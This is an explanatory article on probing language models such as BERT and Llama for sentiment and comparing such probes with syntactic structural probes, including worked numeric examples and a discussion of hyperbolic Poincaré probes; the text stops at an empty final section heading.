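# Probing Transformer Language Models for Sentiment, and How Semantic Probes Differ from Syntactic Ones

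## Sentiment, contextual embeddings and probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out which properties of the input those vectors encode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language processing to about 2015, when researchers first trained such classifiers on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Researchers have since probed full language models for parts of speech, parse trees, factual knowledge and many other properties. Sentiment, the positive, negative or neutral evaluation that a word or text expresses, is a convenient target because people who review films also rate them, so labelled text is plentiful. Probes usually recover sentiment with high accuracy, but it is much less clear what that accuracy shows about how the language model works.

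### How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has one of 128,000. Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table, so "cheap" starts with the same vector in "cheap tickets" as in "a cheap plot twist". A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

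Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each token position, a set of weights over the positions in the text, and brings in information from the positions with large weights. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before; both add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the account in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes to this for a single position:

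h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention part and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward part. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel in which information that an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something removes it. In a model that generates text, a final matrix turns the last position's vector into one score per vocabulary token, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token.

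The vector h(l) at a given position is a contextual embedding because the surrounding text has altered it. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the size of this effect in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. In every layer, the best single fixed vector for a word explained on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual embeddings, and the embeddings of one word in different sentences grew less alike in the upper layers. The 5% figure includes all effects of context, such as grammar and topic, so it does not measure how much a word's sentiment shifts. It does mean that a probe on these vectors has access to much more than a list of the words in the text.

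How much of the surrounding text an embedding can reflect depends on the kind of model. In an encoder such as BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, so the embedding of the first word can reflect the last one. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the text on either side. In a decoder, such as the GPT and Llama models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next token. The vector for "good" in "good, if you are six years old" is therefore unaffected by the clause that follows it. Only the last position has access to the whole input, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full text.

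Differences in size and training data often confound comparisons between encoders and decoders. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Seq vs Seq* by training pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that differ only in attention direction and training objective. The encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generating text. Research has nevertheless moved largely to decoders, so older probing results mostly concern BERT and newer ones GPT-style models. A finding about layers or token positions in one type of model may not hold for the other.

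### Word sentiment, sentence sentiment, emotion and valence

Researchers use the word "sentiment" for several quantities that a probe could target, and these can disagree about the same text.

Word sentiment is the evaluation that a word tends to carry across many texts. A copy of one film-review dataset on Hugging Face includes a file that measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary an "expected rating". Sentence sentiment is the evaluation that the whole sentence expresses. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reviewer's complaint that a film "does n't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Nearly all the content words are favourable, but the sentence is negative. A probe that had learned only to add up word sentiment would misclassify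 it, though it would classify many other sentences correctly.

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed Llama models for positive versus negative sentiment and for six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. They treat the emotions as a more detailed form of sentiment, but the two sets of labels do not correspond exactly. Anger and sadness are both negative, and surprise can be positive or negative.

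Valence is how positive or negative an emotion is, as human raters score it on a scale instead of sorting it into classes. It describes a feeling rather than a reviewer's verdict, and the two can differ. Most people would put grief near the negative end, but "a superb portrait of grief" is a positive review.

### The film-review datasets

Most of the labels in this literature come from three collections of film reviews. All three have positive and negative classes, but the labels apply to different things.

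Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, collected 10,662 snippets, most of them one sentence long, from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The dataset is called Movie Review or Rotten Tomatoes. Each snippet has the label of the review it came from, so the label records the critic's opinion of the film, which the snippet may not express. Pang and Lee point out that a review can recount many good points before it describes a fatal flaw.

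The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) relabels the Movie Review snippets. Socher and colleagues ran the snippets through a parser, which split some of them and produced 11,855 sentences. Three people then rated each of the 215,154 phrases in the parse trees on a slider with 25 positions, so each label records the sentiment readers perceived in a phrase out of context. Readers rated many sentences as close to neutral, although Movie Review labels every snippet positive or negative. A probe that scores below 100% on Movie Review may therefore be failing on labels that no reader could have guessed.

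Most probing studies use SST-2, the two-class version that drops the neutral cases, but accuracies reported on SST-2 can come from quite different training sets. Di Palma and colleagues list 6,920 training sentences. The version in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that Devlin and colleagues used, has about 67,000 training examples. Most of these must be shorter phrases, since the treebank contains fewer than 12,000 sentences.

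*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 whole reviews. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, a review is labelled negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 out of 10 or lower and positive if they gave it 7 or higher, and no film has more than 30 reviews. The dataset excludes lukewarm reviews, which probably makes the task easier than judging reviews as they come.

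Movie Review and SST share their text, so agreement between their results is weaker confirmation than it seems. Since all three collections are about films, a probe could do well on each by learning patterns specific to writing about films.

### A linear probe and a small example

In Belinkov's set-up, a language model f computes a representation f_l(x) of an input text x at layer l. A probe g is a classifier that maps f_l(x) to a property of the text, here its sentiment. Researchers train g on labelled texts and test it on others while f stays frozen, so the probe's accuracy measures how well sentiment can be predicted from vectors that the original model already computes. Fine-tuning changes the language model as well, so the 93.5% that Devlin and colleagues report on SST-2 for the smaller BERT model after fine-tuning does not measure this.

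A review has many tokens, but a simple probe takes one vector, so the researcher also has to choose a pooling rule, such as averaging the vectors of all tokens or taking only the last token's vector. With BERT, a third option is to use the vector of the special classification token at the front of every text, but Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

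The commonest probe is logistic regression. Write h for the pooled vector, with d numbers in it. The probe has d weights, w, and one constant, b, and it computes the probability that the text is positive:

p = σ(w · h + b), where w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Some studies, such as *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), omit the constant b from the formula. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this means fitting 4,097 numbers.

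The embeddings below are invented and have only two numbers each, so the reader can follow the whole computation. The probe has weights w = (1, 1) and constant b = −1.

| Review | Label | Embedding h | w · h + b | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy to watch" | positive | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Not bad at all" | positive | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| "I wanted to love it" | negative | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 |
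| "A dull mess" | negative | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four reviews correctly. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1, where w · h + b is zero, separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. Neither coordinate could separate them alone, because the negative "I wanted to love it" scores higher than the positive "Not bad at all" on the first, and the negative "A dull mess" scores higher than the positive "A joy to watch" on the second.

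The probe's weights form an arrow at right angles to the border. Moving an embedding along the arrow changes the predicted probability, but moving it parallel to the border does not, so (3, 0) and (1, 2) both get 0.88, however much the two texts differ in other ways. When an embedding has 4,096 numbers, the border is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, and the weights still form a single arrow. Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat the weight vector of a sentiment probe as a candidate for the model's sentiment direction.

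The arrow's direction matters more than its length. Doubling w and b leaves the border in place but changes the four probabilities to 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. When a line separates the training texts perfectly, scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so researchers normally penalize large weights. Because a probe's confidence depends partly on that penalty, it is a poor measure of how strongly the model encodes sentiment.

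### Three meanings of "where"

For a 20-token review, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 computes 640 contextual embeddings, one for each token after each of its 32 layers. Asking where the sentiment is in these embeddings can mean three things.

Researchers can locate sentiment by layer, training a separate probe on each one and comparing the accuracies. In the Llama models that Di Palma and colleagues probed, positive and negative sentiment were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, and the six emotions in earlier ones.

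The location of sentiment information can also mean its token position. Di Palma and colleagues give the pair "My name is XYZ and I'm happy" and "I'm happy because my name is XYZ". In the second sentence, the last token comes well after "happy", and its vector may or may not encode the sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models also store sentiment information at commas and names, which express no sentiment themselves.

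It can also mean which direction within a vector. Elhage and colleagues explain that we speak of directions because rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single one of the 4,096 numbers to represent sentiment. Tigges and colleagues report one direction that captures most of the sentiment information across a range of tasks. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, also find a stable shared direction, but when they compare positive and negative accounts of the same event, most of the difference between the two vectors lies outside it. Whether sentiment has a single direction or a larger subspace is still an open question.

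Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the others. For example, the best layer for the last token may not be the best layer for an average over all tokens, and the weights of a probe trained at layer 10 may be useless at layer 25.

Training a probe requires only reading the model's vectors, which leaves its output unchanged. In an intervention, the researcher changes a vector while the model is running, for instance by removing its component along the sentiment direction, and observes whether the output changes. The difference matters because language models carry a lot of information that their answers do not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to models that process both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present, requiring a one-word answer. Linear probes on the residual stream could also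 recover the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly, though the question was not about them. Similarly, a language model might not use the sentiment information that a probe can read from it.

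## What syntactic and semantic probes are built to recover

Researchers can train a syntactic probe and a sentiment probe on the same contextual embeddings. The syntactic probe predicts how the words of a sentence fit together grammatically, while the sentiment probe predicts one aspect of what a word or text means. Linguists have long treated grammar and meaning as separable. Their stock example is Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical. Probes separate the two less cleanly, because word meaning can help a syntactic probe guess the grammar, and the sentiment of a sentence depends partly on its grammar.

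### The structural probe

The best-known syntactic probe is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). It is built to recover the dependency tree, a diagram in which a line, or edge, joins each word to the word it depends on. In "Critics loved this film", the subject "critics" and the object "film" both depend on the verb "loved", and "this" depends on "film". The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so "critics" is one edge from "loved" and three from "this".

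Distances in the tree can be very different from distances in word order. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four edges away.

To train the probe, Hewitt and Manning ran sentences with known trees through a frozen model and kept one layer's embedding h_i for each word i. The probe itself is a matrix B. It transforms the difference between two embeddings, and the squared length of the result is the predicted distance:

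predicted distance between i and j = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances d(i, j). For a sentence of n words, the error to minimize is

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of words. The matrix is necessary because embeddings encode much more than grammar, so two words may be far apart in the original space for reasons that have nothing to do with the tree.

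Suppose a model has these invented embeddings for the four words: "critics" (1, 0, 3), "loved" (0, 0, 0), "this" (−1, 1, 2) and "film" (0, 1, 0). Suppose also that training has produced a matrix B with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which keeps the first two numbers of each embedding and drops the third.

| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
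| critics, loved | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| loved, film | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| this, film | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| critics, film | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| loved, this | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| critics, this | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Finally, researchers turn the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes using Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the remaining word closest to any word already in the tree. Starting from "critics" and using the distances after B, the algorithm adds "loved", "film" and "this", each at distance 1, which produces the correct tree. With the distances before B, it first joins "critics" to "this", which is wrong, and then adds "film" and "loved" correctly.

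The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of the true tree's edges that also appear in the predicted tree. Here it rises from 2 out of 3 before B to 3 out of 3 after. The score ignores which of two joined words depends on the other ("undirected") and whether the relation is subject, object or something else ("unlabelled"). Hewitt and Manning recover some of the direction with a second matrix, trained so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates the word's depth in the tree.

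The probe got the whole tree right even though it put "critics" and "this" at distance 5 instead of 3. No matrix with two rows could have fitted all six distances exactly. An exact fit needs a separate direction for each edge, at right angles to the others, so that the squared lengths of the steps add up and three steps of length 1 give a squared distance of 3. A 20-word sentence would need 19 such directions. BERT's embeddings have 768 or 1,024 numbers, but Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in UUAS once B had 64 or 128 rows, so the probe needs only a fairly small part of the space.

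On newspaper sentences, the probe reached a UUAS of 79.8% at layer 7 of the smaller BERT model. Joining each word to the next scored 48.9%. ELMo word vectors with no information about context or position scored 26.8%, but passing them through a network with random, untrained weights raised this to 59.8%. The 20-point gap between that network and BERT is therefore better evidence of learned syntax than the 79.8% alone.

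### Relating words and describing them

For a 20-word review, a sentiment probe predicts one label, while a structural probe predicts 190 distances between pairs of words. Adding the same vector to every embedding in the review would leave all the differences h_i − h_j, and therefore the structural probe's predictions, unchanged, but it could change the label predicted by a sentiment probe on the average embedding. A model could therefore encode that a whole sentence is positive in a way that no structural probe would detect.

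| | Structural probe | Sentence-sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Distances in the dependency tree | Positive or negative evaluation |
| Unit with a label | Each pair of words in a sentence | A phrase, sentence or review |
| Relates or describes | Relates words to one another | Describes one text |
| Usual metric | UUAS, or the correlation between true and predicted distances | Accuracy |
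| Score from random guessing | About 10% UUAS on a 20-word sentence | About 50% with two equal classes |
| What the words alone give away | Little about which words are joined: 26.8% UUAS in Hewitt and Manning's test | Often the answer, since favourable reviews tend to use favourable words |

An 80% score therefore means different things for the two probes. A syntactic probe can recover about half the edges from word order alone, whereas the shortcut for a sentiment probe is vocabulary. Contextual embeddings allow this shortcut because they still encode which word they belong to. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can identify the token very well in the earliest layers, less well in the middle layers and somewhat better again in later ones. A sentiment probe could thus learn little more than a list of good and bad words, especially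 in early layers, and detecting this requires a comparison with a lexical baseline.

The label "semantic probe" covers tasks that have little in common. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a probe for the sentiment of single words, built by adapting a structural probe to curved space. A word-sense probe predicts which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "cheap" means inexpensive or tawdry. A semantic-role probe predicts who did what to whom. For example, critics are the ones who love the film in both "Critics loved this film" and "This film was loved by critics", though the grammatical subject changes. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) gives such a probe the embedding of a verb or other predicate, concatenated with the embedding of one of its arguments. A coreference probe predicts whether two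 expressions, such as "the film" and "it", refer to the same thing.

Some semantic probes recover a property of a word or text, such as sentiment or word sense, while others recover relations between expressions, such as semantic roles or coreference. Syntactic targets also include both properties, such as part of speech, and relations, such as those in a dependency tree. In the most common comparison, if a structural probe and a sentiment probe work best at different layers, the reason could be either that only one target is syntactic or that only one is a relation. Comparing word sentiment with part of speech, or semantic roles with dependency trees, would be a fairer test.

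### Semantic probes that borrow the syntactic form

A semantic probe can even use the structural probe's method almost unchanged. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, fit distances between sentences instead of words. Their data are pairs of sentences that people rated for similarity of meaning from 0 to 5. They rescaled the ratings into differences l between 0 and 1 and trained a matrix M to minimize

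(‖M(r_i − r_j)‖ − l_ij)²

where r_i and r_j are the embeddings of the two sentences. There is no tree to recover, so the score is the rank correlation between predicted distances and human ratings.

In the last layer of the larger BERT model, the original embeddings gave a correlation of 0.58, which rose to 0.71 after M reduced them from 1,024 dimensions to 64. A matrix that kept all 1,024 dimensions scored only 0.56, which suggests that it overfitted a fairly small dataset. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, reached 0.77, while the larger decoders mostly stayed between 0.56 and 0.58.

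This ranking did not hold for a different semantic task. Nikolaev and Padó also used datasets in which one sentence either follows from another or contradicts it. On one of these, SNLI, the best accuracy was 93.9% when the probe only had to place a sentence closer to one that follows from it than to one that contradicts it. When the probe had to classify each pair separately by the angle between the two vectors, the best accuracy was 77.3%, and decoders did better than encoders. The number of useful dimensions also fell, from at least 128 in the easier version to no more than 16 in the harder one. The size of a "semantic subspace" therefore depends partly on how the researcher phrases the task, and there is no obvious reason why a sentiment subspace would differ. Nikolaev and Padó suggest that the method would also suit ratings of emotional intensity.

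Other researchers have adapted the structural probe to recover relations of meaning instead of grammar. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) adds a task based on hypernymy, the relation between a general term and a more specific one, such as "animal" and "dog". In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, object layouts and similar structures. Their probe uses the distance between two embeddings to predict how closely two people or objects are related, and the direction of the difference to predict the type of relation. They stated the relations in random order so that the probe could not simply rely on word order. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the correlation for distances peaked at about 0.80, around layers 12 to 15, and was close to zero with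 random weights. Distance-based probes can therefore succeed on semantic structure as well as syntax.

### How much syntactic probes depend on word meaning

A syntactic probe is supposed to recover grammar, but in ordinary sentences the meanings of the words also give clues to the grammar. In a sentence with "critics", "loved" and "film", for example, the critics are far more likely than the film to be doing the loving. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested how much probes rely on such clues. They trained probes on normal English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. In these sentences, made-up words with suitable endings replace many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The correct syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

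Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested two probes on large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was the perceptron probe, which also predicts distances but is trained directly to get the spanning tree right. All the scores were lower on the nonsense sentences. The perceptron probe's UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

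The structural probe was scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared with a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts the most common edges for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a second baseline that joins each word to the next.

These results show that probes trained on normal text pick up something besides grammar, but it is less clear that this is meaning. Besides lacking meaning, made-up words are unfamiliar to the models, which have had no chance to learn how they behave, and to the probes, which were trained only on embeddings of real words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the weakness may lie in the probes and draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode.

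*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) makes nonsense sentences by swapping real words for others that occur in the same grammatical context. For example, a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. On English sentences, a probe on multilingual BERT attached 74.2% of words to the correct word in the original text and 70.4% in the nonsense. For mGPT, a multilingual decoder, the figure fell from 58.9% to 53.4%. Faulty grammar may explain some of these drops, since human judges accepted only 78% of a small sample of the English nonsense sentences.

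The drops are much smaller than 15.4 points, but the figures are not directly comparable because the probes, models and metrics differ. The contrast does not show that meaning is irrelevant, because the swapped words keep their usual grammatical behavior, which is a kind of lexical information.

The most likely explanation is that syntactic probes rely on information about how each word usually behaves in a sentence, and much less on whether the sentence makes sense.

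Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in naturally occurring variation. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, how predictable a word was from its context made little difference to syntactic probes on Mistral, Llama 2 and BERT. Structure mattered far more. Putting a few adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by about 40 percentage points. Nonsense words also affect what models do, not only what probes recover. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), models did better on grammars based on sentence structure than on grammars based on linear word order, but this advantage was smaller with made-up words than with English ones.

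Researchers can also try to remove word meaning from the embeddings. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) subtracted each word's initial lookup-table vector from its contextual embedding before training syntactic probes on 32 models. This removes the initial vector but not what later layers have computed from it. The probe scores did not reliably predict how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, so there is a gap for syntax, too, between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses.

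Even the correct tree depends partly on the choice of annotation scheme. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which BERT and ELMo scored better on Universal Dependencies than on a more surface-oriented scheme in most languages. Universal Dependencies is arguably closer to meaning, because it tends to join content words directly, while the alternative routes more links through function words such as prepositions.

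### Why sentence sentiment depends on grammar

"The film is funny, not dull" and "The film is dull, not funny" contain the same words but express opposite opinions. A probe that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores must give both sentences the same total, so it can classify at most one of them correctly. To get both right, a reader has to know which adjective "not" applies to.

In that example it is enough to look at the next word, but often it is not:

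- "I do not think people will find this film funny."
- "People who do not like musicals will find this film funny."

In both sentences, "not" comes well before "funny". In the first, it modifies "think", and the negation carries over to the clause that depends on "think", which includes "funny". In the second, it belongs to a clause that only describes the people, so "funny" stays positive. The dependency tree shows this difference, which can't be found by counting the words between "not" and "funny".

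Contrast has a similar effect. Readers usually give more weight to the clause after "but", so "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" sounds like a recommendation, while "The acting is superb, but the plot is thin" sounds like a warning. With "although", the order matters less than which clause is subordinate. "Although the acting is superb, the plot is thin" and "The plot is thin, although the acting is superb" both lean negative.

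Grammar alone does not determine a sentence's sentiment either. "The film manages to be funny" and "The film fails to be funny" have the same tree, but the first is praise and the second is criticism, only because the verbs differ in meaning. Sentence sentiment depends on both word meanings and the way grammar combines them.

If a syntactic probe depends on word meaning, its score overstates how much grammar it has recovered, because its target is supposed to be independent of meaning. A sentiment probe can legitimately depend on grammar, since grammar helps determine a sentence's sentiment. A linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot determine which adjective "not" applies to. If it classifies both "funny, not dull" and "dull, not funny" correctly, the model's layers must already have combined "not" with its neighbours, whether by grammar or by a simpler rule about adjacent words. High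 accuracy on ordinary reviews is much weaker evidence of this, because adding up the words gives the right answer for most of them.

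## Syntax and sentiment probed in the same model

Studies of syntax and studies of sentiment usually use different probes, which makes their results hard to compare. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same probe for both, training it on BERT once to recover dependency trees and again to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their Poincaré probe is a version of the structural probe that measures distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space with much more room far from its centre than flat (Euclidean) space has.

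### Why trees fit better in hyperbolic space

A tree in which every node has two children has 1,024 nodes at depth 10. If we draw it on a flat sheet with the root in the middle and each generation one step further out, the nodes at depth 10 crowd onto a circle with a circumference of about 63 steps. In a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1, a circle of the same radius has a circumference of about 69,000 steps, because circumference there grows exponentially with radius, just as the number of nodes does with depth.

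The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. Distances stretch towards the edge, so a point at radius 0.5 is 1.1 from the centre, a point at 0.9 is 2.9 away, and a point at 0.99 is 5.3 away. The shortest paths also bend towards the centre. If two points at radius 0.99 lie in directions at right angles from the centre, the hyperbolic distance between them is 9.9, only slightly less than the 10.6 of a detour through the centre. In flat space, the direct route would be 29% shorter than the detour. A tree behaves similarly, since the only path between two words on different branches goes through the point where the branches meet.

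Crowding is worse in spaces with fewer dimensions, so curvature should help most there, and Chen and colleagues found that it did. With two dimensions, the flat probe had a UUAS (the share of the tree's edges recovered) of 24.3% and the Poincaré probe 40.5%. In their main experiments, they allowed the Poincaré probe 64 dimensions, and the gap was about 4 points.

### Recovering the tree

The probe first multiplies each word's embedding h_i by a matrix P, which reduces BERT's 768 numbers to 64. The exponential map then moves the resulting vector v into the ball:

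exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v / ‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v and squeezes its length to below 1. A second matrix Q then transforms the point inside the ball, using the hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication, to give the word's final position q_i. Training adjusts P and Q to minimize almost the same error as in the flat structural probe:

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − d_H(q_i, q_j)²|

Here d(i, j) is again the distance in the tree, and d_H is hyperbolic distance. Chen and colleagues say that Q is redundant in theory and that they included it to keep training numerically stable.

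At layer 7 of the smaller BERT model, UUAS rose from 79.8% with the flat probe to 83.7% with the Poincaré probe. The gains were larger for long sentences and for edge types that tend to join distant words. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the score fell slightly, from 26.8% to 25.8%. Chen and colleagues emphasize this result because they want a probe that scores well only when the embeddings contain syntax. A probe that also scores well on context-free vectors is learning the grammar in its own training. They show how easily this can happen with a flat probe trained on distances and depths together. Adding a small recurrent network, which processes the sentence word by word, raised its score on the context-free vectors from 20.1% to 68.4%, but its score on BERT only from 73.8% to 79.3%.

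The 4-point gain does not establish that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues gave the flat probe two matrices as well. This alone had no effect (79.9%), but adding a simple non-linear function between the matrices raised UUAS to between 84.0% and 84.5%, at least as high as the Poincaré probe. These flat probes also scored about 4 points higher than the Poincaré probe on the context-free vectors, so their scores separated the two kinds of embedding slightly less well. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* also improved on the linear probe in all six languages tested, using a different non-linear function and no extra parameters. The most likely explanation is that BERT encodes some of its syntax non-linearly, and hyperbolic distance is one of several ways to recover it.

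Another of the gains can't come from curvature. Chen and colleagues also trained a probe to predict each word's depth in the tree from its squared distance to the centre of the ball. By their formulas, this distance is exactly twice the length of the vector before the exponential map, so the predicted depth is the same as in a flat probe, apart from a constant factor that the matrix can absorb. The share of sentences in which the probe found the root word still rose from 88.0% to 91.3%, so the cause must be some difference in training or set-up.

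Later work has not settled the geometry. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses flat space but acknowledges that this is an assumption and lists hyperbolic space as an alternative. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) treats the question as open for current models and proposes a test that needs no trained probe. The test samples token vectors four at a time and measures how far the distances among them depart from those in a tree. Because it uses whole vectors, it could not show whether a syntactic subspace within them is tree-like.

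### Replacing the tree with two anchors

For sentiment, Chen and colleagues kept P, Q and the exponential map but replaced the tree with two anchor points, one positive and one negative. They used the Movie Review snippets, with 8,528 for training and 1,067 for testing. The probe adds up distances over all the words in a snippet:

positive score = Σ d_H(q_i, c_neg)

negative score = Σ d_H(q_i, c_pos)

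Here c_neg and c_pos are the anchors. Distance from the negative anchor raises the score for "positive", and the probe predicts the class with the higher score. Each word's net contribution to "positive" is therefore its distance from the negative anchor minus its distance from the positive one. If one word is closer to the positive anchor by 1.0, another is closer to the negative anchor by 0.4 and the rest are equidistant from both, the total is 0.6 and the probability of "positive" is 0.65.

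This probe adds up the votes, so, like a linear probe on averaged embeddings, it can handle negation only if BERT has already changed the words' embeddings.

Chen and colleagues describe sentiment as a hierarchy with the anchors at the top, but two opposite poles have little tree structure, so the argument about crowding gives no clear reason to expect curvature to help. The Poincaré probe was still more accurate than the flat probe. At layer 9, it classified 84.9% of the test snippets correctly, compared with 81.7% for the flat probe. At layer 10, the scores were 84.2% and 83.5%.

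Training could move the anchors in those runs, but Chen and colleagues also tried fixing them in advance at opposite positions. The flat probe then lost 3.3 points at layer 9 and 4.4 at layer 10, while the Poincaré probe lost 0.7 at layer 9 and gained 0.3 at layer 10. They consider this strong evidence that BERT encodes sentiment in a special geometric way. However, the fixed anchors are 2 units apart in the flat space and 4 apart in the Poincaré ball. A word's vote cannot exceed the distance between the anchors, so if the flat probe also adds up ordinary distances, a single strong word can count for twice as much in the Poincaré probe. That may explain part of the difference without any special geometry in BERT.

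### How much context adds

Chen and colleagues also ran both tasks on embeddings that contain only the words' positions and on context-free word vectors, taken from ELMo for syntax and GloVe for sentiment. The BERT row below gives results from layer 7 for syntax and from each probe's better layer for sentiment (layer 10 for the flat probe and layer 9 for the Poincaré probe).

| Embeddings | Syntax, flat (UUAS) | Syntax, Poincaré (UUAS) | Sentiment, flat (accuracy) | Sentiment, Poincaré (accuracy) |
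|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Words without context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| BERT | 79.8 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 84.9 |

BERT's contextual embeddings improve on words alone by 53 to 58 points for syntax but only about 8 for sentiment. The ranking of the simple baselines also reverses between the two tasks, since position alone helps only with syntax and words alone help mostly with sentiment.

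Points gained in syntax and in sentiment are not equivalent, and a sentiment probe has less room to improve because guessing already gets about half of the labels right. It is somewhat fairer to compare the share of remaining errors that each gain removes. With the Poincaré probe, BERT removes 78% of the errors that the context-free vectors leave in syntax and 35% of those they leave in sentiment, which is a smaller contrast but still a large one. When the baseline uses position instead of words, the gain for syntax drops to between 31 and 38 points.

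Context could contribute more or less than 8 points to sentiment. Some Movie Review labels can't be guessed from the snippet, so context might account for most of the possible improvement. On the other hand, BERT and GloVe differ in much more than context, including their training data. BERT's own lookup-table vectors would be a cleaner baseline.

A sentiment probe that scores 85% on BERT may therefore get most of its accuracy from vocabulary. The remaining 8 points could reflect how BERT combines words, but average accuracy over all snippets can't show whether BERT combines them correctly.

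### Words and hand-made sentences

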